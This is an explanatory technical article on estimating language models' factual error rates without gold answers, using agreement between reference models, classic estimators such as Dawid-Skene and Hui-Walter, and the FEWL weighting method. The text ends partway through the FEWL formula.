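# Estimating the factual error rates of language models without an answer key, using other models' answers as references

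## Factual errors, answer keys and substitute references

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions fluently whether or not the answers are true. Evaluators normally measure how often a model is wrong by giving it questions with known answers and counting the mismatches. Some newer methods replace the known answers with other language models' answers to the same questions, and treat agreement as evidence that an answer is true.

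TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, includes the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" Suppose the *target model*, the model whose errors the evaluator wants to measure, answers that the seeds will grow inside you. A person has written the correct answer, which is that the seeds pass through you and nothing happens. This is the *gold answer*, and the gold answers to a whole set of questions make up its *answer key*. The target's answer contradicts the gold answer, so it counts as an error.

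Without the answer key, the evaluator asks two other off-the-shelf models, the *reference models*. One answers "Nothing happens", and the other answers that the seeds can sprout in your stomach. The target's false answer matches the second, so it gets a simple *proxy score* of 0.5. A proxy score is any score computed from reference models' outputs instead of gold answers. With only the second reference model, the false answer would have scored 1. The evaluator cannot tell from agreement alone whether two models are repeating the same folk belief or both have the fact right.

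### What counts as an error

A model's factual error rate is the share of its answers, or of the claims in them, that are false. The rate depends on which unit is counted, because a long biography with one wrong date is a false answer even if its other twenty claims are true.

Papers more often use the term "hallucination", but they define it differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title. In 40% it meant any factual error, in 35% only a confident one, in 21% a departure from a source text, and in 4% an inconsistency within the answer. Kim and colleagues favour the confident-error definition, under which "I don't know" is never a hallucination. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, also include irrelevant or self-contradictory answers.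 Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define a hallucination as a departure from the model's training data or its input, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong without hallucinating. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to unify these definitions as inaccurate modelling of some "world", and want every evaluation to state which world it checks against. For factual errors that is the real world, and it is enough to define a hallucination as a false statement that a model presents as fact.

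A model's error rate depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, declined 83% of them and got 48% of the rest wrong, so it gave false answers to about 8% of all the questions. If refusals count as errors, its error rate is 91%. GPT-4o rarely declined, and was wrong on 45% of the questions it attempted and about 43% of all the questions. The small model's error rate is therefore slightly higher than GPT-4o's on attempted questions, about a fifth of GPT-4o's when only false answers are counted across all questions, and far higher when refusals also count as errors.

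### Why a key may be missing

Cost is the most obvious reason to do without an answer key. Wei and colleagues put a human evaluator at more than $16 an hour, and scoring 1,000 answers with FEWL, their method of weighting reference models, at less than $0.30. Only a specialist can write the gold answer to a hard question of statute law or medicine, and for a question at the edge of research, perhaps only a handful of people can, or nobody yet. Keys also go out of date as office-holders and records change. A published key can end up in the training data of later models, so Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation. Even a complete key may contain mistakes.

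### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

A proxy score can do one job well and be useless for another, and papers report success at quite different jobs.

| Task | What the score has to achieve | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a true answer from a false one | Put the true answer above the false one for the same question | Share of pairs in the right order; guessing gives 50% |
| Flagging single wrong answers | Mark wrong answers as more suspect than right ones, across many questions | AUROC; guessing gives 0.5 |
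| Ranking models | Order several models by accuracy | Rank correlation with the order from gold answers, from −1 to 1 |
| Estimating an error rate | Give a figure, such as 23% | Distance from the true rate, in percentage points or as mean squared error |

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random right answer and a random wrong answer in the correct order. The two answers usually come from different questions, so the score has to mean the same thing for a question about chemistry as for one about football, which isn't necessary when comparing two answers to the same question.

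A proxy can rank models correctly and still get their error rates wrong. If it puts three models' error rates at 10%, 20% and 30% when the true rates are 30%, 40% and 50%, its rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is 20 points too low. AUROC has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on where the line between right and wrong is drawn. Estimated rates therefore have to be judged by their distance from the true rates. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), for example, compares estimators by mean squared error, the average squared gap between estimate and truth, which penalises steady bias as well as random scatter.

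High agreement on individual answers doesn't guarantee a matching error rate either. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that they rejected. Its estimate of GPT-4o's error rate was therefore 37.9%, compared with 28.0% from the human ratings.

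### Deciding whether two answers match

Comparing a model's answer with a reference, whether a gold answer or another model's output, requires a *similarity function*, which is a rule for scoring how close two answers are in meaning. The choice of function affects the estimated error rate more than one might expect.

The scoring method that takes the least computation counts shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both answers, divides its length by the length of each answer, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Suppose the reply is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" and the gold answer is "1813". One word matches, out of twelve in the reply and one in the gold answer, so the fractions are 1/12 and 1, and the score is 2/13, about 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.3, this correct reply counts as wrong,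 while the wrong reply "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a gold answer of "24 episodes" and counts as correct. The cut-off also varies between evaluations. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) lists some that set it at 0.5 and others that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0.

Other similarity functions try to get at meaning:

- Embedding methods such as BERTScore turn text into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists lie.
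- Entailment models classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.
- Claim-by-claim methods split both answers into small statements and check each one.
- A model acting as judge reads the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, tested judges by adding errors to correct answers in four steps, such as a wrong date or country, and checking whether the scores fell. A claim-by-claim method tracked the added errors better than the judges did.

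*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the choice of grading method can distort the evaluation of hallucination detectors. These detectors give each answer a suspicion score without seeing the gold answer, mostly from signs of the model's own uncertainty. Testing one requires labels for which answers were wrong, and many earlier papers had made those labels with ROUGE. The study collected answers from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to about 11,600 questions from three standard sets. It labelled every answer twice against the same key, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and recomputed each detector's AUROC.

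The score for perplexity, a detector that flags answers built from words the model gave low probability, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. A detector that had looked strong was now not far above chance. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides by the lower score; relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy, which groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are, fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. Some scores rose, such as semantic entropy for Llama on TriviaQA, which went from 0.769 to 0.832.

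Answer length explains much of this. ROUGE-L gives long answers lower scores, so any measure that correlates with length will predict labels based on ROUGE. On NQ-Open, the length of Mistral's answers alone had an AUROC of 0.934 under ROUGE labels, higher than any of the detectors, and 0.634 under the judge's labels.

The measured error rates moved as well. These are the rates on NQ-Open that follow from the paper's accuracy figures, with refusals counted as errors:

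| Prompt | Target model | Error rate, ROUGE-L | Error rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | Llama | 75.8% | 56.8% |
| No worked examples | Mistral | 92.2% | 61.0% |
| Five worked examples | Llama | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Five worked examples | Mistral | 79.1% | 64.2% |

Within each row, the answers and the key stay the same and only the similarity function changes. That change shifts Mistral's error rate by 31 points when there are no worked examples. With five worked examples, which model is better depends on which of the two labellings is used.

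Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge agreed with them much more than ROUGE did (agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.14). The gap would be smaller on ordinary answers, because the study picked cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed. Still, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a judge given the correct answer matched a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), in a small check of 50 pairs per dataset, found that ROUGE-L was acceptable for short answers and that long answers were much harder to grade. Grading by word overlap probably does the least harm when answers are about as short as those in the answer key.

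Random labelling mistakes would have been less of a problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if each label flips with probability p, a detector's AUROC becomes AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p (this is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common). With p at 0.1, a detector at 0.80 drops to 0.74 and one at 0.70 drops to 0.66, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. Systematic mistakes can reverse the order, and an author can exploit this by choosing a similarity function that favours a particular detector. Perplexity ranked among the top three detectors in 12.5% of settings under an average of several judges, and in 44.4% when Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately picked the function that suited it. The errors of reference models may also be either random or systematic.

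Judges can also grade by their own answers instead of the reference, which matters more for substitute references than for gold answers because reference models are sometimes wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, swapped the reference answers in four question sets for wrong ones and had judges grade against them. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it kept rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set. When the reference is wrong, a judge that behaves like GPT-4o may occasionally mark a true answer correct, but the score then depends on both the reference model's knowledge and the judge's, in unknown proportions.

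### Other ways to work without a key

Using other models' answers as references is one of several substitutes for an answer key. Another is checking answers against retrieved documents, such as Wikipedia articles. This brings in evidence from outside the models, but it works only when a document covers the question.

A judge can also grade an answer without a reference, using only the question and a list of criteria. It gives a verdict but no answer of its own, so the evaluator cannot see what it would have accepted as correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, reviews the known weaknesses of judges. For example, judges favour their own output, and an earlier study found that two small judges' verdicts were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with human ratings.

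The best-known alternative compares a model with itself. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that has learned a fact will repeat it, while invented details will vary between attempts. Their method draws 20 more answers from the same model, with more randomness, and asks a judge whether each one supports a given sentence of the original answer. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's suspicion score is the average over the samples. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still used a version of this method as a baseline.

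Manakul and colleagues tested it on 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, written by the early model GPT-3, with human labels for all 1,908 sentences. For flagging false sentences, it scored 93.4 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to AUROC. Random scores would get 73, because 73% of the sentences were false. A more informative test is ranking whole passages by how false they were, where the rank correlation with human labels was 0.78, or 0.56 with BERTScore in place of the judge. Replacing the model's own samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the judge's correlation to 0.86 but left BERTScore's at 0.56, so the better reference helped only when the similarity function could use it.

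A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times looks reliable if its answers are compared only with each other. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues more generally that detectors without outside knowledge measure a model's confidence or consistency, not its correctness. Some methods address this by using other models. *SAC3* (2023) added a separate verifier model to the consistency check, and *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from several models so that the rest can outvote one that is consistently wrong. The vote helps only if the other models don't share the mistake. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) acknowledges that its own cross-model method assumes consensus indicates accuracy and may amplify biases that model families have in common.

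## What disagreement with another model says about the error rate

The simplest substitute for an answer key is one strong model's answers. Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, used GPT-4 this way when it was among the best models available. They selected 500 difficult requests from about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. For each request, GPT-4 read the top five passages from a web search and wrote a reference answer. GPT-4 then marked the target model's answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the reference, but not if the target admitted it couldn't do what the user asked. The measured rates ranged from 18.64% for GPT-4-Turbo to 99.20% for Alpaca 7B, a small early open model. Alpaca's rate is near 100% because Zhu and colleagues kept only requests on which it had hallucinated.

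Three experts checked 20 reference answers from the substitute key and found hallucinations in one (5%), so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. Without the web search, GPT-4 hallucinated on 20%. The judge, also GPT-4, was less reliable. It gave the same verdict as the human experts on 14 of 20 GPT-4-Turbo answers, and of the seven answers that either side called hallucinated, they agreed on only one. The figure of 18.64% therefore combines mistakes by the target, the reference and the judge. The effect of the reference is easiest to see with a judge that always recognises when two answers match.

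### One reference model

Let a be the target's accuracy, so that its error rate is 1 − a, and let r be the reference's accuracy. Each question has one right answer and m wrong ones. The two models agree if both are right, and also if both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong answer. If they err independently and every wrong answer is equally likely, then

P(agree) = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)/m

"Independently" means *conditional independence* here: given the correct answer, one model's answer carries no further information about the other's.

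If a target model is 80% accurate and a reference model is 90% accurate on a test with four options per question (m = 3), both are right on 72% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.7%. They therefore agree on 72.7%, and an evaluator who treats the reference's answers as the key reports an error rate of 27.3% for the target, when its true rate is 20%.

The gap has an exact breakdown, which holds whether or not the errors are independent:

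apparent error = true error + P(target right, reference wrong) − P(both wrong, same answer)

In the example this is 20% + 8% − 0.7%. A weak reference raises the estimate because some right answers fail to match it, while shared mistakes lower the estimate because they count as agreement. If the two models' errors are independent and the target does better than guessing, the estimate is always too high. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, note that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when its evaluators treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig similarly warn against assuming that a senior clinician is never wrong.

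An evaluator who knows r can solve the formula for a:

a = (P(agree) − (1 − r)/m) / (r − (1 − r)/m)

With r = 0.9 and m = 3, the formula recovers a = (0.727 − 0.033)/(0.9 − 0.033) = 0.8. For free-form answers, m is large and independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the formula simplifies to a = P(agree)/r. If the references are 95% correct, GPT-4-Turbo's 18.64% disagreement rate would imply an error rate of 14.4%. That figure is unreliable, though, because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are closely related and very likely share some mistakes.

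If the reference beats random guessing (r > 1/(m + 1)), P(agree) rises with a. Under these assumptions, even a mediocre reference puts several target models in the right order, but their agreement rates differ by less than their accuracies do. With four options, two targets ten points apart in accuracy differ by 8.7 points in agreement with a 90% accurate reference, but by only 3.3 points with a 50% accurate one, so telling them apart with the weaker reference takes many more questions.

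Apparent error rates can rank models in the wrong order when one of them is related to the reference. Suppose the target with 80% accuracy comes from the same model family as the reference with 90% accuracy and repeats all of its mistakes. The target's apparent error rate is then only 10%, so it ranks above an unrelated target with 88% accuracy, whose apparent error rate is 20.4%.

Usually nobody knows r, because measuring it requires the missing answer key. A single agreement rate can't determine both r and the target's error rate. For example, 72.7% agreement is consistent with a target that is 80% accurate and a reference that is 90% accurate, or with those accuracies swapped. It is also consistent with one model being perfect and the other 72.7% accurate. Even if the models' errors are independent, the target's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 27.3%.

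### Three models and no key

A third model makes the problem solvable. The algebra is simplest for questions with two options, such as yes or no, where two wrong models always agree. Define b = 2P(agree) − 1, which is 0 when two models agree half the time and 1 when they always agree. Substituting the formula for P(agree), with m = 1, gives

b = (2a − 1)(2r − 1)

Each pair's b is thus a product of two numbers, one for each model. With three models, multiplying two of these products and dividing by the third leaves only the first model's number, squared:

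(2a₁ − 1)² = b₁₂ × b₁₃ / b₂₃

Models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement | b |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Models 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Models 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For model 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for model 2 and 0.7 for model 3. The evaluator has recovered error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% without using any gold answers.

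But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.1. Three models with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same table, because reversing every answer of every model leaves all the agreements unchanged. The evaluator has to rule this out by assumption, and assuming that most of the models are better than chance is enough. The evaluator can then identify a single worse-than-chance model among better ones because it disagrees with them more than half the time. If most of the models were worse than chance, the evaluator would mistake each model's error rate for its accuracy.

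For questions with K options, the same method works with b replaced by (K × P(agree) − 1)/(K − 1). The mirror solution is then often impossible, because it would require a negative accuracy, as it does for a model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions. Weak models are still a problem because the formula divides by b₂₃, which can be smaller than its sampling error. Two models with 55% accuracy on two-option questions have a b of 0.01, while the sampling error of b with 500 questions is about 0.045.

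### When the errors are not independent

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that models make on the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose three models each get 20% of two-option questions wrong, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5. If the errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 4% of the questions. The correlation adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, so each pair is wrong together on 12% and right together on 72%. Each pair therefore agrees on 84% of the questions, compared with 68% for independent models. Each b is now 0.68, and the three-model formula gives an error rate of 8.8%, less than half the true rate. Using one model as the key would give 16%, which is also too low.

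A more sophisticated analysis of the same answers wouldn't reveal whether the models' errors are correlated. Three models that each err independently on 8.8% of the questions would all agree on 76% of them, and each would be the odd one out on 8%. The three correlated models produce the same proportions. If the right answers are split evenly between the two options, everything the evaluator observes can be the same in both cases.

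Models' errors can be correlated even if the models share no misconception. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every model gets the easy 70% of questions right and guesses between two options on the hard 30%. Each model is therefore right on 85% of the questions. If their errors were independent, two models would both be right on 72.25% of the questions, but in fact they are both right on 77.5%. The guesses are independent, so the correlation comes entirely from the varying difficulty. With three such models, each pair agrees on 85% of the questions, so the formula gives an error rate of 8.2% instead of 15%. An evaluator who could separate the easy questions from the hard ones would get the right error rate for each group, but separating them takes some outside knowledge.

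Correlated errors sometimes produce an impossible result. If an evaluator knows the accuracy of one of the models with 20% error and uses that model as the only reference, agreement of 84% implies that the target is 107% accurate. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a subtler sign, based on the fact that a model's accuracy on a finite set of questions is a ratio of whole numbers. The independent example above ended in the square root of 0.64, which is exactly 0.8, but the correlated one ended in the square root of 0.68, which no ratio of whole numbers can equal. An irrational root like this proves that the errors weren't exactly independent on those questions. But the test is very strict, because even unrelated models will rarely have a correlation of exactly zero on a given set of questions.

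### From medical records to classifiers

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patients' true responses. Their model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each recorded answer for each possible true answer. An observer can therefore be good at recognising one condition and poor at another. The calculation starts from a guess at the true answers, commonly the majority vote, and then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

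1. Estimate each observer's confusion matrix by comparing the observer's answers with the current guess.
2. Recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, with more weight on observers who now look reliable.

One model with 90% accuracy can outweigh two with 70% accuracy. If the two weaker models answer yes, the stronger one answers no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that yes is correct are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.6 to 1, which is a probability of 38%. Squaring 0.7/0.3 assumes that the two weaker models make errors independently. If one of them copied the other, the probability would be 21%.

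Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, especially when the majority vote is a poor starting point.

Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if doctors apply both to two populations with different disease rates. The six unknowns are the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the share of sick people in each population. The results of both tests in one population form a two-by-two table with three free numbers, so two populations provide six. A single population would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

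Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The estimated false-negative rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by bacterial culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. The estimates are close to these rates, but the comparison covers only missed cases, not false alarms. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is less obvious for two skin tests, or for two language models that learned from much of the same text.

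An evaluator could apply this design to language models by having the target and a reference model mark claims as true or false in two sets, one containing mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. The design works only if each model has the same error rates on both sets, which is doubtful if one set is harder.

Parisi and colleagues replaced the repeated guessing with linear algebra, for classifiers that answer yes or no. They code yes as +1 and no as −1 and calculate the covariance of each pair of classifiers, which measures how far their answers vary together. With independent errors, the covariance of classifiers i and j is

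(1 − d²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

where d is the share of questions whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no. The symbol π stands for balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on these two groups of questions. This is the product rule for b again, adjusted for an uneven mix of answers. A matrix built from such products has rank one, and its leading eigenvector, a list with one number per classifier, ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy.

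In a simulation with 100 independent classifiers and 600 questions, the truly best classifier ranked first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. Parisi and colleagues also ran 33 machine-learning methods on 17 real datasets. The classifiers were approximately independent on some datasets, but on others many made identical errors.

The paper also analyzes a "cartel", a group of classifiers that follows a target of its own instead of the truth. A very small cartel gets no weight if its target is unrelated to the truth. By the paper's formulas, each perfect follower adds 1 to the cartel's strength, while an independent classifier with 70% balanced accuracy adds only 0.4², or 0.16, to the side that follows the truth. Three identical cartel members would outweigh ten such classifiers, and the ranking would then measure how closely each classifier followed the cartel. Language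 models that share a misconception are a milder case, because they still get most other questions right.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows how to estimate error rates, rather than only a ranking, for three or more independent yes/no classifiers. The method combines the covariances with how often each classifier answers yes and how the answers vary together in groups of three. From these it estimates each classifier's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. The error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. The paper also proves that, for more than two categories, pairwise statistics of this kind can't in general recover the full confusion matrices.

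Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), tried to estimate error rates without assuming that classifiers err independently. They tested classifiers that decide whether a phrase names something in a given category, such as a river or a fruit. Each classifier used different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs that occur near the phrase. The three-classifier solution, which assumes independence, missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates were impossible. Even with different evidence, pairs of classifiers made joint errors roughly nine times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

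If classifiers' errors are not independent, there are too few agreement rates to determine the error rates. N classifiers have 2ᴺ − 1 individual and joint error rates, but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues therefore chose, among all the solutions that fit the agreement rates, the one with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers, this reduced the average gap between the estimated and true error rates to 0.5 percentage points. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a story, the average gap was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

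The preference for low dependence is still an assumption, and it can be wrong. The three models with 20% error and a correlation of 0.5 agree exactly as often as independent models with 8.8% error would, so this method would also return 8.8%. Some outside information helps. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints, such as the rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive categories. A set of answers that breaks such a rule must contain at least one error, even if all the classifiers agree. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets.

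### Language models as annotators

Recent versions of these methods use language models in place of annotators, the people who label data. The older statistical models don't neatly fit factual questions, because a confusion matrix needs categories that mean the same thing throughout, and option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next.

Ai and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the options of each question, so that the letters carry no information and one accuracy per model is enough. They then look for the accuracies for which the formula above predicts agreement rates closest to the observed ones. Each model's vote gets the weight ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)), where K is the number of options and x is the model's estimated accuracy. On two-option questions, one model with 90% accuracy outweighs two with 70%, as in the earlier example. On four-option questions, the two weaker models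 outweigh the stronger one, because independent models seldom pick the same wrong option out of three.

The table shows the accuracy of the combined answers of four models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (choosing the better of two replies) | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU (four-option exam questions) | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
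| ARMMAN (predicting who will leave a maternal health programme) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The gains over majority voting are small but consistent. On MMLU, the best single model still beats the weighted vote, although an evaluator without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was. Ai and colleagues also selected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. On those questions, weighting the votes raised accuracy from 17.23% to only 24.79%. These tests all measure the accuracy of the combined answer, and a better vote doesn't guarantee that the estimated accuracies behind it are close to the true ones.

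The second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, doesn't use the models' accuracies. It adjusts the vote for each answer using how often each pair of models agrees across the whole dataset. In one example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. Both guessers are wrong on a quarter of the questions, which ties the vote, so a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time. Inverse Surprising Popularity is always right, because the accurate pair agree on every question and the guessers don't. However, two identical copies of a guesser would also agree on every question, and the method would give their answers just as much weight.

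*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends the Dawid-Skene model to open-ended questions. The extended model treats the probability that an LLM assigns to its answer as a noisy observation of whether the answer is true. It also accounts for how answers relate in meaning and estimates each LLM's reliability. On three question-answering datasets, it was better than existing methods at identifying true answers and abstaining from false ones.

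*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) comes closer to estimating an error rate. It uses verdicts from several model judges to estimate a win rate, which is how often one model's output beats another's. Its statistical model gives each judge two unknown accuracies, one for real wins and one for real losses, and initially treats every win rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Fitting it to the verdicts produces a probability distribution over win rates. The same method could estimate a factual error rate if the judges ruled on whether answers were true. If the judges' errors were correlated, the distribution would be too narrow and could be centered on the wrong value.

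Labels from two annotators on one dataset are not enough to determine the annotators' error rates, by Hui and Walter's count. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to only two language models, but it added information by setting the starting values with 400 human-labelled examples and assuming that the models are more often right than wrong.

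*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the Dawid-Skene model with GLAD, which accounts for varying difficulty by giving each item a difficulty score and each annotator a single ability score. GLAD can therefore explain why all the language models fail on the same hard questions, but it can't describe a language model that errs mostly in one direction. Neither Dawid-Skene nor GLAD covers misconceptions that language models pick up from the same sources. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that both assume conditional independence, and that language models with common training data violate this assumption.

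Plain agreement has nevertheless tracked accuracy closely in some recent studies. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The settings with more agreement were also the ones with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four models reported which way the symbols on eye charts pointed, each in two modes. Agreement with the most common answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998:

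| Model | Disagreement with the consensus | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, fast mode | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Grok, fast mode | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemini, fast mode | 55.8% | 57.0% |

All three estimates are slightly too low, as they would be if the models shared mistakes. The consensus worked because the most common answer was correct on most charts. On one chart, every symbol pointed right and the models shared a bias towards answering "right", so they agreed on the correct answer for the wrong reason. If the symbols had pointed left, the same bias would have led them to agree on an incorrect answer.

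*NepPlural* (2026) describes a case where agreement between models was misleading. Several models labelled Nepali comments about migration with a persona, such as "Pro-Migration". When the instructions forced them to choose one for every comment, the models agreed with each other but assigned personas to comments that expressed none. A check based on agreement would have accepted these labels, and only comparison with human labels revealed the error. Models that could answer "no persona" scored between 0.75 and 0.86 against human labels, compared with 0.75 for a native speaker. Because the forced choice led all the models to make the same error, adding more models under the same instructions would only have made the false labels look more certain.

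## FEWL: weighting reference models and correcting for generic answers

The methods described so far estimate a model's reliability from how often it agrees with other models across a dataset. FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs), by Wei and colleagues, estimates each reference model's reliability separately for each question. A reference model that is strong in chemistry and weak in football can therefore count for more on the chemistry questions. FEWL works on free-form answers, and it lowers the score of answers so generic that they would also resemble a reference model's answers to other questions.

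The weights are based on the idea that wrong answers are easier to recognise than right ones. Even when nobody knows the right answer to a question, a language model can make up 25 wrong ones, and a good reference model's answer shouldn't resemble any of them.

### From a question to a score

Given a question, the target's answer and a set of reference models, the evaluator does the following:

1. Put the question to every reference model.
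2. Ask a language model, such as GPT-3.5, for 25 intentionally wrong answers, each paired with a corrected version that denies it.
3. Measure how similar each reference's answer is to the closest corrected answer, and subtract its similarity to the closest wrong answer. The result is the reference's expertise gap.
4. Convert the gaps into weights that add up to 1.
5. Find neighbouring questions, which are other questions in the dataset on similar topics, and collect the references' answers to them.
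6. Reward the target's answer for resembling the references' answers to the question itself, and penalise it for resembling their answers to the neighbouring questions.

For the question about eating watermelon seeds, the wrong answers include that the seeds will grow inside you, that they cause stomach ulcers, and that they are poisonous. The corrected version of "Watermelon seeds are poisonous" is "Consuming watermelon seeds does not pose a threat of poisoning." The prompt specifies a reworded denial instead of the same sentence with "not" added. "Watermelon seeds are not poisonous" would have a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.89 to the claim it denies, so the rewording presumably makes the two easier to distinguish with a similarity function.

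A corrected answer is true if the original was false, but unlike a gold answer, it may contain very little information. Suppose a reference model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* came out and answers 1815 instead of 1813. The 25 wrong answers may not include 1815, and the similarity of "1815" to "The novel did not appear in 1799" doesn't depend on whether 1815 is right. The expertise gap probably works best on questions like those in TruthfulQA, where most people who get the answer wrong believe one of a few well-known falsehoods.

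The wrong answers also come from a language model, which may have misconceptions of its own. A model with the misconception that watermelon seeds sprout in the stomach could leave that claim off its list of wrong answers. It could even list "Nothing happens" as a wrong answer, which would lower the weight of a reference model that answered correctly.

Wei and colleagues considered asking each reference model whether its answer matched the wrong and corrected ones, but decided that the extra queries would take too long. Instead, they measure text similarity with a model from Vectara, which takes about 30% as long as querying a language model.

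### The formula, with numbers

If rᵢ is the expertise gap of reference i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

This function is called a softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. Now let sᵢ be the similarity between the target's answer and reference i's answer to the same question, and let pᵢ be the average similarity between the target's answer and reference i's answers to the neighbouring questions. With N references, the score is

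FEWL = (1/N) Σᵢ [ g\*(wᵢsᵢ) − f\*(g\*(pᵢ)) ]

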